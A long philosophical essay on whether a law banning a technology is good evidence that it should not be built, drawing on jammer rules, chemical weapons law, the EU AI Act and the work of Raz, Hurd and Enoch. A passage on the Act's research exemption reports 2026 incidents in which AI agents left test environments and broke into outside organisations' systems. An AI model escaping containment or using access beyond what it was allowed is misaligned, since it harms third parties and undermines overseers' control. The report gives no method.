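# Whether a Law Against a Technology Is Good Evidence That It Should Not Be Built

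## What the inference claims

When a government forbids people to build, sell or use a technology, many infer that the technology probably should not exist. People draw this inference about weapons, drugs, radio equipment and software. The question of when the inference is sound belongs mostly to the philosophy of law, where writers have long argued over how legal rules bear on what people ought to do.

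Suppose some engineers can build a cheap box that blocks mobile phone signals, and a theatre owner wants to buy one to stop phones ringing. Before they start, the engineers learn that the box is illegal in the United States. Jessica Rosenworcel, then chairwoman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US radio and telephone networks, said in her *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* (2022) that nobody may make, import, sell, ship or operate a signal jammer, even for use only in a business, classroom or home. The only exemption is a limited one for federal law enforcement. The engineers now know that the box is illegal, but they wanted to know whether to build it.

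Engineers who know that phone jammers are illegal could conclude that they should not build one by assuming that lawmakers had a good reason for the ban. In this case they would be right. The FCC explains that jammers can stop people from completing emergency calls and can interfere with the networks that police, fire and medical crews use. A 2012 FCC consumer alert describes a phone jammer in an office building that disrupted a nearby fire department's communications; investigators traced it to an accountant. Engineers designing a jammer to keep a theatre quiet might never have thought about its effect on a nearby fire station.

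### The argument in four steps

Written out for any system S, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The law prohibits building S.
2. Prohibitions of this kind mostly track good reasons against the thing they prohibit.
3. Nothing special about S, or about this law, defeats that presumption.
4. So S probably should not be built.

The premises could all be true and the conclusion false, because "mostly" allows exceptions. People rely on such arguments all the time. For example, most bridges that inspectors close are unsafe, inspectors have closed this one, and nothing suggests that they made a mistake, so a sensible driver takes another road.

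The inference depends mostly on the wording of premise 2, and two of its phrases are ambiguous. "Of this kind" can mean all laws, all bans on devices, or only bans on radio equipment, and a person could believe that one of these groups has a good record while doubting another. "Good reasons" could mean only that there was something to be said against the technology. That is true of almost any technology, so a ban could rest on a good reason that the benefits easily outweigh. To support the conclusion, the premise has to mean something much stronger, that these bans mostly fall on things that the reasons, taken together, count against.

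Critics object to the argument in different ways. A lawyer for the engineers might deny premise 1, arguing that the ban doesn't cover this box, perhaps because the customer is a federal police agency with an exemption. A cynic about politics denies premise 2 and sees no general link between what legislatures forbid and what is bad. A reformer may think well of legislatures in general but deny premise 3, arguing that this ban is a mistake or that this project lacks the danger that worried the lawmakers. People who use civil disobedience to change a law usually hold a similar view. Another critic accepts the conclusion but thinks people should comply because the law commands it, whatever the ban may indicate about jammers. This critic treats law as a practical authority, whose commands are themselves reasons to act, while the four-step argument treats it as a theoretical authority, more like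 a well-informed adviser.

### What "should not be built" means

To say that a system should not be built is to say that, on balance, the moral and prudential reasons count against building it. Philosophers call each of these a pro tanto reason, meaning that it counts to some extent but others can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. Whether to tell it depends on which reason defeats the other. In the theatre, two hours without ringing phones is a real reason in favour of the jammer, but the chance that someone in the building cannot call an ambulance outweighs it.

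Prudential reasons count as well as moral ones, so there can be good reason not to build something even when building it would not be wrong. According to *Information About GPS Jamming*, a single violation of the American ban on jammers can bring penalties of tens of thousands of dollars, seizure of the device and imprisonment. Building a jammer that could not hurt anybody might still be foolish because of the fine, but showing that it was wrong would take a further argument. People who say that a technology "shouldn't be built" because it is illegal often do not distinguish these two objections, even though the risk of punishment does not show whether the device is bad.

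What someone ought to do can depend on whether we count all the facts or only those the person knows. In an example the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Judith Thomson, flipping a light switch at home will, by a freak coincidence, badly burn the neighbour. Given all the facts, the person at the switch ought to leave it alone, but given what that person knows, flipping it is fine. The engineers are in a similar position before they learn about the fire station. The four-step argument concerns the full balance of reasons, including those the engineers have not noticed, and it includes "probably" because they are estimating that balance without knowing all the reasons. The law is useful as a clue only to a builder who does not already know every relevant fact.

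### Entailment, evidence and ground

People tend to conflate three claims when they say "it's illegal, so it's wrong". The entailment claim is that everything illegal is wrong. The evidential claim is that an act is more likely to be wrong if it is illegal. The grounding claim is that the ban itself, or breaking it, is part of what makes the act wrong. The four-step argument needs only the evidential claim, extended to cover imprudence as well as wrongness.

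Few philosophers defend the entailment claim, and the legal philosopher David Enoch rejects a close relative of it. In *Reason-Giving and the Law* (2011), he calls the thesis that a legal requirement necessarily gives people a genuine reason to comply "so clearly false". He grants that legal reasons exist in the way that chess reasons and reasons of macho honour exist, but a man may have an honour-reason to fight a duel and no real reason to fight it. Enoch compares the "legal" in "legal reason" to the "imaginary" in "imaginary friend", since having an imaginary friend does not entail having a friend. One possible law so stupid or corrupt that it gives nobody a reason to obey would be enough to refute the thesis.

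In the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, whose text Fordham University reproduces, the United States Congress ordered the return of people who had escaped from slavery, wherever in the country they had fled. The Act "commanded" all good citizens to help when officers required it. Anyone who knowingly hid a fugitive faced a fine of up to $1,000 and up to six months in prison, and owed the claimant a further $1,000 for each fugitive lost. Hiding fugitives was therefore illegal, but it was not wrong, and many of the people who did it acted admirably. Because the entailment claim is universal, this one clear exception refutes it.

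The Act does not refute the evidential claim. To do that, a critic would have to show that legislatures forbid harmless and valuable things as readily as bad ones, and a single example cannot settle that question, whether it is a monstrous statute like this one or a sensible ban on jammers. The Act does illustrate how premise 3 fails. Even in 1850, a reader could see that this law was unusually flawed. Congress barred the alleged fugitive from testifying at the hearing, and it set the fee of the commissioner who decided the case at ten dollars if he sent the person back and five if he found the proof insufficient. Such features give a reader specific reasons to withdraw the trust they might otherwise place in a law.

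The grounding claim needs more care, because a version of it is true. Enoch distinguishes between ways one person can give another a reason. In purely epistemic reason-giving, one person points out a reason the other already had, as when someone plans to tell a colleague exactly what he thinks of him and a friend warns that the scene will damage relations in the department. Enoch calls a second kind triggering. When a grocer raises the price of milk, she gives her customers a new reason to buy less of it, because the change in price activates a reason they already had to save money.

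Laws can work in both ways, and in Enoch's view they often work like the price of milk. A ban may give people a reason to comply by attaching a penalty, solving a coordination problem, creating expectations that others rely on, or making compliance a fair share of a common decision. On the website AskPhilosophers, the philosopher Stephen Maitzen argues that murder would remain wrong in a society that forgot to outlaw it, while the philosopher Andrew Pessin suggests that running a red light is probably wrong precisely because it is illegal (Maitzen and Pessin 2014). Pessin adds that if breaking the law is in general wrong, other things being equal, then even murder is wrong in very small part because it is illegal.

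The four-step argument depends on epistemic reason-giving. Enoch grants in a footnote that law sometimes gives reasons in this way, but sets it aside as neither central nor problematic. He is right to do so for his purposes, since he is asking whether law has any special power to create reasons. But epistemic reason-giving is the important case for someone deciding whether to build a device.

One way to tell whether a law is evidence of a reason or its ground is to ask whether the reason would exist if the legislature had never acted. Without the ban, a jammer would still cut off the fire crew, so the ban is evidence of that reason, but there would be no fine, so the ban creates that reason and is its ground. The Fugitive Slave Act likewise created a prudential reason not to hide a fugitive, by making it dangerous. It was not evidence of a moral reason against hiding anyone, because no such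 reason existed.

Some philosophers would object to this distinction. Kearns and Star, in *Reasons as Evidence*, argue that a reason to do something simply is evidence that one ought to do it. If they are right, any ban that is evidence against building jammers is also a reason against building them. Even so, the ban would not be what makes building them wrong. Kearns and Star use the example of a suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon, which are a reason to believe that he is the murderer, though they did not make him the murderer. Their view also risks counting the same thing twice. Once the engineers have learned about the danger to emergency calls, they should not count both the danger and the ban at full weight, since much of the ban's value as evidence came from indicating that danger.

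### Whether enactment shows much about the public good

The most serious doubt about the evidential claim is that laws may be passed to serve private interests. Public choice economists, who study politics as an arena of self-interest, have a standard account of how bad laws pass. A small group with a great deal to gain from a rule lobbies for it, while the cost is spread across millions of people who hardly notice. The makers of an old device, for example, might use their influence in the legislature to get a new one banned. On this account, the enactment of a ban shows that somebody wanted it badly, but leaves open whether it does the public any good.

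Legal philosophy offers support for the doubt. Gardner (2010), in *Law and Morality* (published as "Ethics and Law"), points out that some lawmakers have no moral aims and use legislation for profit, revenge or power. They must still present their rules as morally binding, because that is part of acting as a legal official. The moral language officials use to announce a ban is therefore poor evidence of why they passed it. Gardner concludes that people have no general reason to presume that deference to the law is justified.

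The overall benefits of legal systems support the inference less than they seem to. A defender can plausibly argue that legal systems as a whole do far more good than harm, that life without one is usually terrible, and that a state whose laws mostly injured its own people would struggle to survive. But most of that good may come from the rules against violence, theft and fraud that nearly every society has. An engineer needs to know how well a country regulates new technology, and a country could do that very badly while having excellent laws of the other sort.

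Still, a selfish motive behind a law does not make the law a bad one. The encyclopedia's entry on reasons gives the example of a corrupt finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax may still reduce child obesity. The jammer ban is somewhat similar, since it protects both the phone companies' use of their frequencies and the public's access to an ambulance. When a narrow interest has driven a ban, its enactment loses most of its value as evidence, and the engineer has to judge the device directly on its merits. The cynic needs to show that narrow interests often drive the kind of ban in question, which a theory of lobbying alone cannot establish.

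### Two views of law and morality

The two main traditions in the philosophy of law disagree about what law is, and in particular about whether it has a moral character, but both can accept the evidential claim. Legal positivists hold that the existence and content of a law depend on social facts, such as what a legislature enacted, and not on the law's merits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* quotes the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin: "The existence of law is one thing; its merit and demerit another." This view rules out treating legal validity as proof of moral soundness, but it allows that laws are in fact usually valuable, and the evidential claim requires no more than that.

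Natural lawyers hold that law has a moral point, the common good, and that people cannot properly understand law without reference to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law Theories* compares their slogan that an unjust law is not a law to "a disloyal friend is not a friend". On this reading, an unjust law exists but fails at what laws are for, so the slogan does not imply that every law is just, and natural lawyers expect some laws to be bad. They also go further than the evidential claim, since they think that a validly made law normally creates a moral obligation, which serious injustice defeats. Positivists disagree about whether there is such an obligation. H. L. A. Hart allowed a limited duty to obey, based on fairness, while Joseph Raz denied even a presumptive duty, including in a just state. Raz's position is useful for testing the inference because someone who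 holds it can owe the jammer law no obedience and still have good reason to suspect, from the law's existence, that jammers are dangerous.

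## What a ban forbids, and the reason behind it

The four-step argument starts from a law that prohibits building a system. The American jammer law does this, but most laws that lead people to call a technology illegal forbid something narrower. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The company has to make and test the drug to get approval, so the ban on sale is no argument against making it. Britain bans private possession of most handguns, but licensed firms can still make them for the police. Rules against flying drones near airports don't stop companies from making drones. A radio amateur needs a licence to transmit, which suggests that untrained people can cause trouble with transmitters but gives no reason to think that nobody should build one.

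Some illegality involves no ban. In many American states, a firm that blasts rock with explosives must pay for the damage it causes, however careful it was. The firm may still blast, so it has to decide whether the work is worth doing once it counts the damage. Patent law forbids building a patented device without the owner's permission, but patent offices grant patents for inventions they judge to be new and useful, so this sort of illegality is, if anything, weak evidence in the device's favour.

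### A treaty against developing weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is one of the few laws that forbid development itself. The treaty took effect in 1997, and almost every state has joined it. In Article I, its members promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. They must also pass criminal laws that hold their own people to the same rules. Premise 1 of the argument is therefore true as soon as a chemist starts designing a nerve gas shell.

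The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon largely by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds only types and amounts that fit that purpose. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics, so a phosgene plant can be lawful, though a phosgene shell never is. A member state may also hold up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, including the nerve agent sarin, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

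Because the definition includes the purpose, anyone who breaks this ban is almost always doing what worried the drafters. The ban is therefore unusually good evidence that whatever it covers should not be built.

### The practices that the EU AI Act bans

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a different structure. Article 5 lists banned practices, and for nearly all of them it forbids placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service, or using it. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) dates the start of these bans to 2 February 2025, when there were eight:

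- manipulating or deceiving people into harmful decisions, including by subliminal techniques
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause serious harm
- scoring people on their behaviour or character, where the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
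- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation
- identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement, with some exceptions

For the last of these, the Act forbids only use.

Legislators added two more bans in 2026, which began to apply on 2 December according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A company that sells an image generator breaks the new rules only if it intends the system to make such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatably do so and lacks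 reasonable safeguards. In April 2026, while legislators were still negotiating, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on automated systems, warned that a ban could go beyond its objective and make careful open-source developers liable for what others do with their software. Under the adopted rules, two companies could sell equally capable image generators, and only the one without safeguards would be breaking the law. An engineer can learn from the rules that image generators need safeguards, but little about whether to build one.

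The legislators also wrote that the new bans should not stop companies "developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. Article 5 leaves out building, but that does not imply approval. The EU based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the internal market, so its rules concern what companies sell and use. A complete ban on use also counts indirectly against building. If nobody may sell or use a social scoring system, there is little reason to build one, apart from what researchers might learn from it.

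### Whether the research exemption covers in-house testing

The Act contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the scientific exemption is narrow, because the Act treats research aimed at a product separately. Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals regulation, which counts work as scientific research only if it is small in scale and done under controlled conditions. On this reading, a company testing a commercial model has to rely on Article 2(8), which no longer applies once the company puts the model to use, even if only its own staff use it.

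In 2026 the scope of these exemptions came into dispute after AI agents, which are models that can take actions on computers, got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against such companies, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, while lawyers argued that the exemption put testing out of its reach, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and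 Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Commission is concerned with the duty of developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. That duty is separate from Article 5, and nobody accuses the companies of a practice Article 5 bans. But the exemptions limit the whole Act, so the outcome will also affect how far Article 5 applies in laboratories.

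Each side has a reasonable case. Lawyers who think the Commission lacks the power can point to the exemption in Article 2(8), which plainly mentions testing. The exemption doesn't cover testing in "real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a trial that a company sets up outside the laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an escape. On the other side, Pistillo notes that for models within the Act's scope, the risk duty covers a model's whole life, including development before release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, adds that models a company never releases may still fall within that scope. If Pistillo is right about Article 2(8), the Commission's power depends largely on whether staff were already using the models for ordinary work when the tests took place.

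### Wrong in itself and wrong because of a law

Lawyers divide offences into mala in se, acts that are wrong whether or not a law forbids them, and mala prohibita, acts that are wrong, if at all, only because a law forbids them. Building a sarin warhead to fire at a town is malum in se. An example of malum prohibitum is using a wireless microphone on the wrong frequency. The FCC gave users of wireless microphones until 12 June 2010 to leave a band of frequencies around 700 megahertz, which it had reassigned to mobile carriers and emergency services. Using the microphones in that band after the deadline was illegal, although the microphones themselves had not changed.

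In *The Authority of Moral Oversight* (2019), the philosopher Christopher Bennett doubts that criminal law gives people new moral reasons not to commit wrongs like murder. He argues that people already had decisive reasons not to do these things, and that the state makes them liable to answer publicly for ignoring those reasons. If so, a country that outlaws sarin warheads gives its chemists no new moral reason not to build them.

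Microphones are a harder case, and philosophers disagree about them. Suppose someone keeps using an old wireless microphone in a remote valley where nobody else uses the radio band. They have broken a rule but harmed nobody. Douglas Husak, in *Malum Prohibitum and Retributivism* (2005), argues that people who think only wrongdoers deserve punishment will struggle to justify it for offences like this, because it is hard to say what the wrong was. Breaking the law would itself be wrong if there were a general moral duty to obey it, but many legal philosophers deny that there is one. R. A. Duff, in *Answering for Crime* (2007), argues that a person who breaks a community's sensible safety rule because they trust their own judgment wrongly claims a privilege they would not want others to have. He calls this a kind of arrogance. His answer works well for drivers who are sure they can handle a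 few drinks, but less well for a pointless rule, where nobody's safety depends on people following it.

Ordinary people also separate illegality from wrongdoing. *Morality Influences How People Apply the Ignorance of the Law Defense* (2007) describes four studies in which participants judged imaginary defendants who had broken a law without knowing it. They were lenient when the defendant's conduct was otherwise good or neutral, but when it was immoral, they sentenced the defendant as if ignorance made no difference.

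The microphone rule was never evidence against microphones, so an engineer can comply with it by choosing another frequency. No similar change would make the sarin warhead acceptable.

### Whether the reason applies to the system

The inference therefore depends on why a ban exists as well as on what it forbids. The reasoning goes like this.

1. A ban is evidence against a system because lawmakers probably had a good reason for it.
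2. That reason concerns some feature of the things they banned, such as a jammer's power to block emergency calls.
3. A particular system can fall under the wording of the ban and lack the feature.
4. If it lacks the feature, the ban may be entirely justified, and the reason for it still counts nothing against this system.

A ban is evidence against a particular system only if the reason for the ban applies to that system. A builder who does not know the reason, or whether it applies, should still treat the ban as a warning, since the reason probably applies to most of what the ban covers. The ban is no longer a warning if the builder has good grounds to think the reason does not apply to this system.

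The ban on inferring emotions at work is a useful test because it rests on two reasons. In the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, the legislators cite employers' power over staff and doubts about the science. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) describes the campaigners' scientific argument that these systems assume a uniform link between facial expressions and inner feelings, an assumption that research has repeatedly contradicted.

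An employee might rehearse a talk at the office and run an app on the recording to see how nervous she looks. Read literally, the ban covers this, because the app infers a person's emotions in a workplace. Nobody else sees the result, so the worry about employers' power does not apply. The worry about the science remains, since the app may report fear where there is none, but the worst outcome is that she takes bad advice about her talk. The ban is therefore much weaker evidence against this app than against a camera that a manager points at staff.

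Real rules can also forbid more than their purpose requires. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish models and code alongside their papers could be liable under the Act, even though its legislators committed to not interfering with science. Unless the published model is itself dangerous, breaking the Act in this way would be evidence of little more than a gap in its drafting.

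Conversely, a system can fall outside a ban's wording but within its purpose. Sharma reports that political compromise narrowed the Act's bans, and that the ban on emotion detection left out its use in criminal investigations. Software that reads suspects' faces during police interviews relies on the same doubtful science as the workplace version, and the police have more power over a suspect than an employer has over staff. An unreliable reading of a suspect's face does little to catch criminals and may help convict an innocent person, so the exception can't be defended on the ground that catching criminals matters more than monitoring workers. An engineer who understands why the workplace version is illegal has at least as strong a reason not to build the police version, which Article 5 allows.

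The same issue arises with the escaped agents. If the lawyers who doubt the Commission's reach are right, the Act did not cover the tests, but outsiders still suffered the break-ins. The legislators exempted research to protect science and innovation, and the recital on research (reproduced on the website AI Act Explorer) still calls for it to meet recognised ethical and professional standards. The exemption is not evidence that a particular test is safe to run.

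### Can builders judge a rule's purpose?

One objection is that builders are the wrong people to decide whether the reason for a ban applies to them. They want their project to go ahead, and they often don't know what worried the lawmakers. The accountant whose jammer disrupted a fire department may well have thought that a small device in one office could do no harm. Some rules also cover harmless cases on purpose. A jammer inside a shielded test room blocks nobody's calls, but an inspector cannot easily tell which jammers will stay in such rooms, and the owner could later sell one to a theatre. If every builder may decide that the rule's purpose does not cover their own device, the rule will protect very few people.

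These are good reasons for a builder to be cautious, but they do not undermine the condition itself. If a rule is broad because inspectors cannot tell cases apart, that is a second reason for the rule. It applies to the shielded jammer too, so a builder who considers only the danger to emergency calls has overlooked one of the reasons for the ban.

Builders often do not have to guess at a ban's purpose, because legislators and regulators often publish their reasons, as the EU did in its recitals and the FCC did for jammers. A builder can also ask the regulator, or an engineer with no stake in the project, whether that purpose covers their product. Self-interest mostly pushes builders toward deciding that they may build, so a builder who concludes that a ban's purpose does not cover their own product needs much stronger support than one who concludes that a legal product shares the fault of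 a banned one. If builders ignored the purposes of rules altogether, they would lose the clearest warning they have against building the police software.

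## Law as advice and law as command

A builder who takes a ban as a warning is treating the law as advice. Lawmakers write laws as commands, however, and most legal philosophers have accepted them as commands. Heidi Hurd argues in *Challenging Authority* (1991) that these philosophers are mistaken and that a law can offer at most advice. If she is right, then apart from the threat of punishment, a ban bears on what an engineer ought to do only as evidence that the technology probably should not be built.

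Hurd begins with a driver who stops at a red light at two in the morning. The night is clear and the road is deserted, but the driver waits anyway and would feel guilty about driving on. If the light were only advice, the driver could see that it was bad advice and go. Instead it seems to work as a command, which leaves no room for considering whether waiting makes sense. Hurd asks whether obeying such a command could ever be rational.

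### Advice, requests and commands

A forecaster who advises people to take an umbrella gives them evidence of reasons to take one, such as rain. Those reasons existed before she spoke, and her advice only makes people more confident of them. Hurd calls a reliable adviser of this kind a theoretical authority.

A friend who asks for help gives people a reason to help that they did not have before, in addition to his need, which may already have been obvious. Philosophers call the new reason content-independent because it comes from his asking, and he could have created a similar reason by asking for something else. Stronger reasons can still outweigh it. Hurd calls the power to create such reasons influential authority.

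When a mother orders her son to take an umbrella "because I told you to", she means her order to settle the matter, not to be weighed against his dislike of umbrellas. Hurd calls the power she claims "practical authority". Raz, whose theory is Hurd's main target, says that a valid command creates a "protected reason", which combines a new reason to do the act with a reason not to act on the considerations against it.

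Engineers could read the ban on phone jammers as advice, a request or a command. If it is advice, it makes them more confident that jammers do harm, and that harm is their reason not to build one. If it is a request, the authorities' asking counts for something, though the benefit of a quiet theatre might conceivably count for more. If it is a command, they should stop weighing the reasons and not build the jammer.

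### The paradox of obeying a command

Hurd thinks that practical authority is incoherent. Slightly shortened, her argument goes like this.

1. If a command bars people from acting on their reasons against an act, they have no practical use for thinking about those reasons.
2. They then have no use for thinking about the other reasons in favour of the act, since there is nothing left to weigh them against.
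3. So the only reason they should consider is that somebody commanded the act.
4. If the command alone made the act rational, any commanded act would be rational, including standing on one's head or flying a kamikaze mission.
5. That is absurd, so something other than the command must make an act rational.
6. So people who act only because of a command are not acting on what makes the act rational, and their obedience is irrational.

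She compares this with an old puzzle about God's commands. If acts are right only because God commands them, then even a cruel act would be right if God commanded it. If God commands them because they are right, then something other than the command makes them right.

Raz's defenders reply with an example of someone who rationally sets their own reasoning aside. At the end of an exhausting day, a businesswoman has until midnight to accept a risky deal. It looks good to her, but she turns it down because she doesn't trust her judgment when tired. Hurd answers that her tiredness is evidence that she has probably added up the reasons wrongly. On this reading, she is still acting on the balance of reasons, knowing that she can't see it clearly.

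Hurd is right about the businesswoman, and her answer also applies to builders whose self-interest inclines them to build a technology. They can treat a ban as a sign that enthusiasm has distorted their judgment of its risks and benefits.

Hurd also considers whether a democratic law might work like a request, creating a new reason that people then weigh with the others. She tries to ground this in gratitude, consent and fairness, among other things, and finds that none succeeds. That leaves theoretical authority. On her view, a legislature that requires written contracts doesn't create a reason to put contracts in writing, but gives people evidence that good reasons already exist, such as preventing fraud. She thinks majority support for a law also matters only as evidence that the law is right.

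Hurd says it would take a good deal of work to show that majorities are reliable about morality, and that nothing in her argument suggests the work would succeed. So she explains how the four-step argument could be the proper use of law, but she does not establish its second premise, that bans mostly track good reasons. If that premise is false, the law has no authority on her view.

### Raz's case for deferring

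Raz can reject step 4 of the paradox because he holds that a command makes an act rational only if it comes from a legitimate authority acting within its powers. His test of legitimacy is the normal justification thesis, which Kenneth Himma quotes in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*. According to this thesis, the usual way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second would probably do better by accepting the first's directives as binding than by acting directly on the reasons that already apply to them. Ordinary reasons therefore still justify obedience, by showing that the authority is worth following.

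A hypothetical regulator judges 90 of every 100 devices correctly, a team of engineers judges 70 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the engineers follow the regulator only when they agree with it, they are following their own judgment and will still get 70 right. They will disagree with the regulator about 34 devices, and the regulator will be right about 27 of those. If they always defer, they will get 90 right. This is why Raz thinks he can match an authority's performance only by letting its judgment "pre-empt mine altogether".

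Hurd's side can point to the other seven devices. If the engineers could tell which seven they were, they could defer on the rest and get 97 right. Raz's advice is best for people who cannot tell which of their disagreements are justified, and that describes most of us, since a mistake usually feels like an insight. It is less convincing when the engineers can show the regulator's mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point. Hurd (2005) still would not argue that it is rational to follow rules against reason, and she urged readers to be suspicious of anyone who promised to make doing so comfortable.

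On both views, a ban matters to a builder only if lawmakers are likely to judge better than the builder would. Raz accepts that a government's authority varies from person to person. In his example, someone with expert knowledge of cars and an excellent moral character may have no reason to accept the government's authority over whether his own car is roadworthy. The two views differ on reliable bans. Raz would have such a ban replace the builder's own weighing of the reasons that lawmakers have already considered, whereas Hurd would have the builder weigh it with everything else.

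Another of Raz's objections concerns rules such as driving on the right. Before there is a rule, neither side of the road is correct, so a legislature has nothing to advise on. Hurd (1990), in *Sovereignty in Silence*, replies that people who habitually consult the legislature will expect others to do the same, so they will all drive on the side it names. Driving on the right then really is safer. The FCC's rule about wireless microphones fits her reply, because once fire crews were using the old frequencies, the rule was good evidence that a microphone there could do harm. On her account, though, lawmakers sometimes help to create the facts that their laws are evidence of.

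### Who would make a good adviser?

If law is advice, builders need to know which lawmakers are good advisers. Most people in political office have access to expert information, as Craig notes in *Raz and His Critics* (2009), but not all of them use it. Hurd argues that people can identify good advisers without already knowing the right answer, just as they can look up a word in a dictionary without already knowing how to spell it. She sets two conditions that people can check without settling the question themselves. An adviser must be trying to find the right answer and must have greater capacity to find it than the person receiving the advice. Capacity includes ways of gathering facts, time to deliberate and an understanding of how one decision affects others.

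In *Sovereignty in Silence*, Hurd asks why anyone should consult a legislature rather than IBM or the Mormon Church. Her answer relies more on institutions than on the character of politicians. A trial may uncover the truth even though the lawyers want to win. Similarly, selfish legislators have to defend their bills in terms of the public interest, and judges then interpret the statutes as if they had a public purpose. Legislatures also bring together people with many points of view and have large resources for finding facts. These are reasons to expect good laws, but Hurd does not test them against the laws that legislatures have passed.

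Her conditions give different results for different lawmakers. For example, a legislature, a safety regulator and the product's design team might each consider whether anyone should make a handheld laser that can light a candle from across a room.

- **The legislature.** Few voters care about lasers, so its members have little to gain from a bad decision, though after news of a dazzled pilot they may be in a hurry to do something. It can hear from pilots, eye surgeons and people with a use for the laser, and its members are used to balancing the interests of strangers. Few of them could follow a technical report on beam power, however, and they might give the whole subject one afternoon.
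- **The regulator.** Its staff can measure the beam, collect injury reports from hospitals and compare the laser with products already on sale. Their motives are decent but lopsided. The public blames regulators when a child loses an eye, and hardly ever blames them for a useful tool that nobody was allowed to buy. A regulator is therefore more reliable about whether a laser is dangerous than about whether the danger outweighs the benefits.
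- **The engineering team.** Nobody knows this particular laser better. But the team gets paid only if the product ships, and it hears from customers much more often than from pilots.

The team knows best what the beam does, and the regulator knows best how often such beams hurt people. The legislature may be slightly better than either at deciding whether the laser is worth the risk, provided it learned the facts. A ban is probably most useful to a builder when a legislature passed it after studying a regulator's evidence.

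Hurd's capacity condition compares the adviser with the person being advised, so the same ban can be much better evidence for one builder than for another. A hobbyist who has never thought about pilots can learn a good deal from a ban on strong lasers, while a specialist in laser injuries may learn almost nothing.

### When the builder already knows the reasons

This brings back the worry about counting the same reason twice. Hurd develops it from the legal scholar Donald Regan's idea of an "indicator rule", which sums up the reasons bearing on a question so that people can follow the rule without working through them. In her example, a client has learned from books, friends and television that two witnesses should sign a will. If a lawyer then tells her the same thing, she can rely on the lawyer instead of those sources, but on this view she would be double counting if she added the lawyer's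 advice to them. Likewise, engineers who already know their laser can blind people might say that a ban on blinding lasers adds nothing.

Hurd replies that this argument would rule out far too much. If people could not count both a weather forecast and the storm clouds it partly rests on as evidence, they also could not count both a thermometer reading and the ice on a lake, since the same cold air causes both. In fact people use all of these together. Advice is causally connected to the thing it concerns, as a thermometer reading is, and can be weighed with the rest of the evidence.

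She is right that a ban is evidence, but her reply does not show how much it should count. Someone who has already read the thermometer learns only a little from seeing ice, mostly that the thermometer is working. How much the laser team can learn from a ban depends on what led to it.

If the regulator had reports of dazzled pilots, a danger the team had never considered, the team should take the ban very seriously. If the regulator knew only about eye injuries, as the team did, the ban still shows that other people thought those injuries outweighed the laser's uses, so the team may have been taking them too lightly. This is useful evidence if the regulator is good at weighing such things. If the regulator simply relied on a safety report the team had written, the ban mostly repeats the team's own opinion, and the team should hardly change its mind.

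Raz avoids the double counting differently, by having a directive replace a person's reasons instead of adding to them. The drawback is that the team would also have to set aside whatever it knows about its own laser that the regulator had already considered. Hurd's approach lets the team keep that knowledge, but the team must judge how far the ban overlaps with what it already knew. Statisticians make such judgments with likelihood ratios, which compare how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false.

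### Enoch's three ways of giving a reason

Enoch distinguishes a third kind of reason-giving, which he calls robust, from the epistemic and triggering kinds that the grocer's milk price illustrated. In *Because I Said So*, William Edmundson uses the example of Wile E. Coyote politely asking Road Runner for a match, which gives Road Runner a weak but robust reason to hand one over.

On Enoch's account, people try to give a reason robustly when they intend to give it, make that intention known, and intend the reason to depend on the other person's recognising that intention. Requests and commands fit this description. Enoch nevertheless thinks that robust reason-giving is a special case of triggering. Brian Bix explains in a Jotwell review (2012) that a friend's request works because people already have a reason to help their friends with small tasks when asked. Likewise, a command can give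 people a reason only if they already had some reason to do what the commander says.

Edmundson thinks Enoch asks too much of commands, because people who issue them rarely care why others comply. If engineers drop their plans for a jammer because they worry about ambulances, without considering the ban, the FCC has everything it wanted.

Edmundson also argues that an authority must be able to make modest mistakes and still be an authority. This requires some value in following its directives even when they are slightly wrong, and he thinks the real mystery is where that value could come from. Someone who uses a ban only as evidence does not have to explain it, because a slightly mistaken ban is then slightly misleading evidence, and there is no value in being misled by it.

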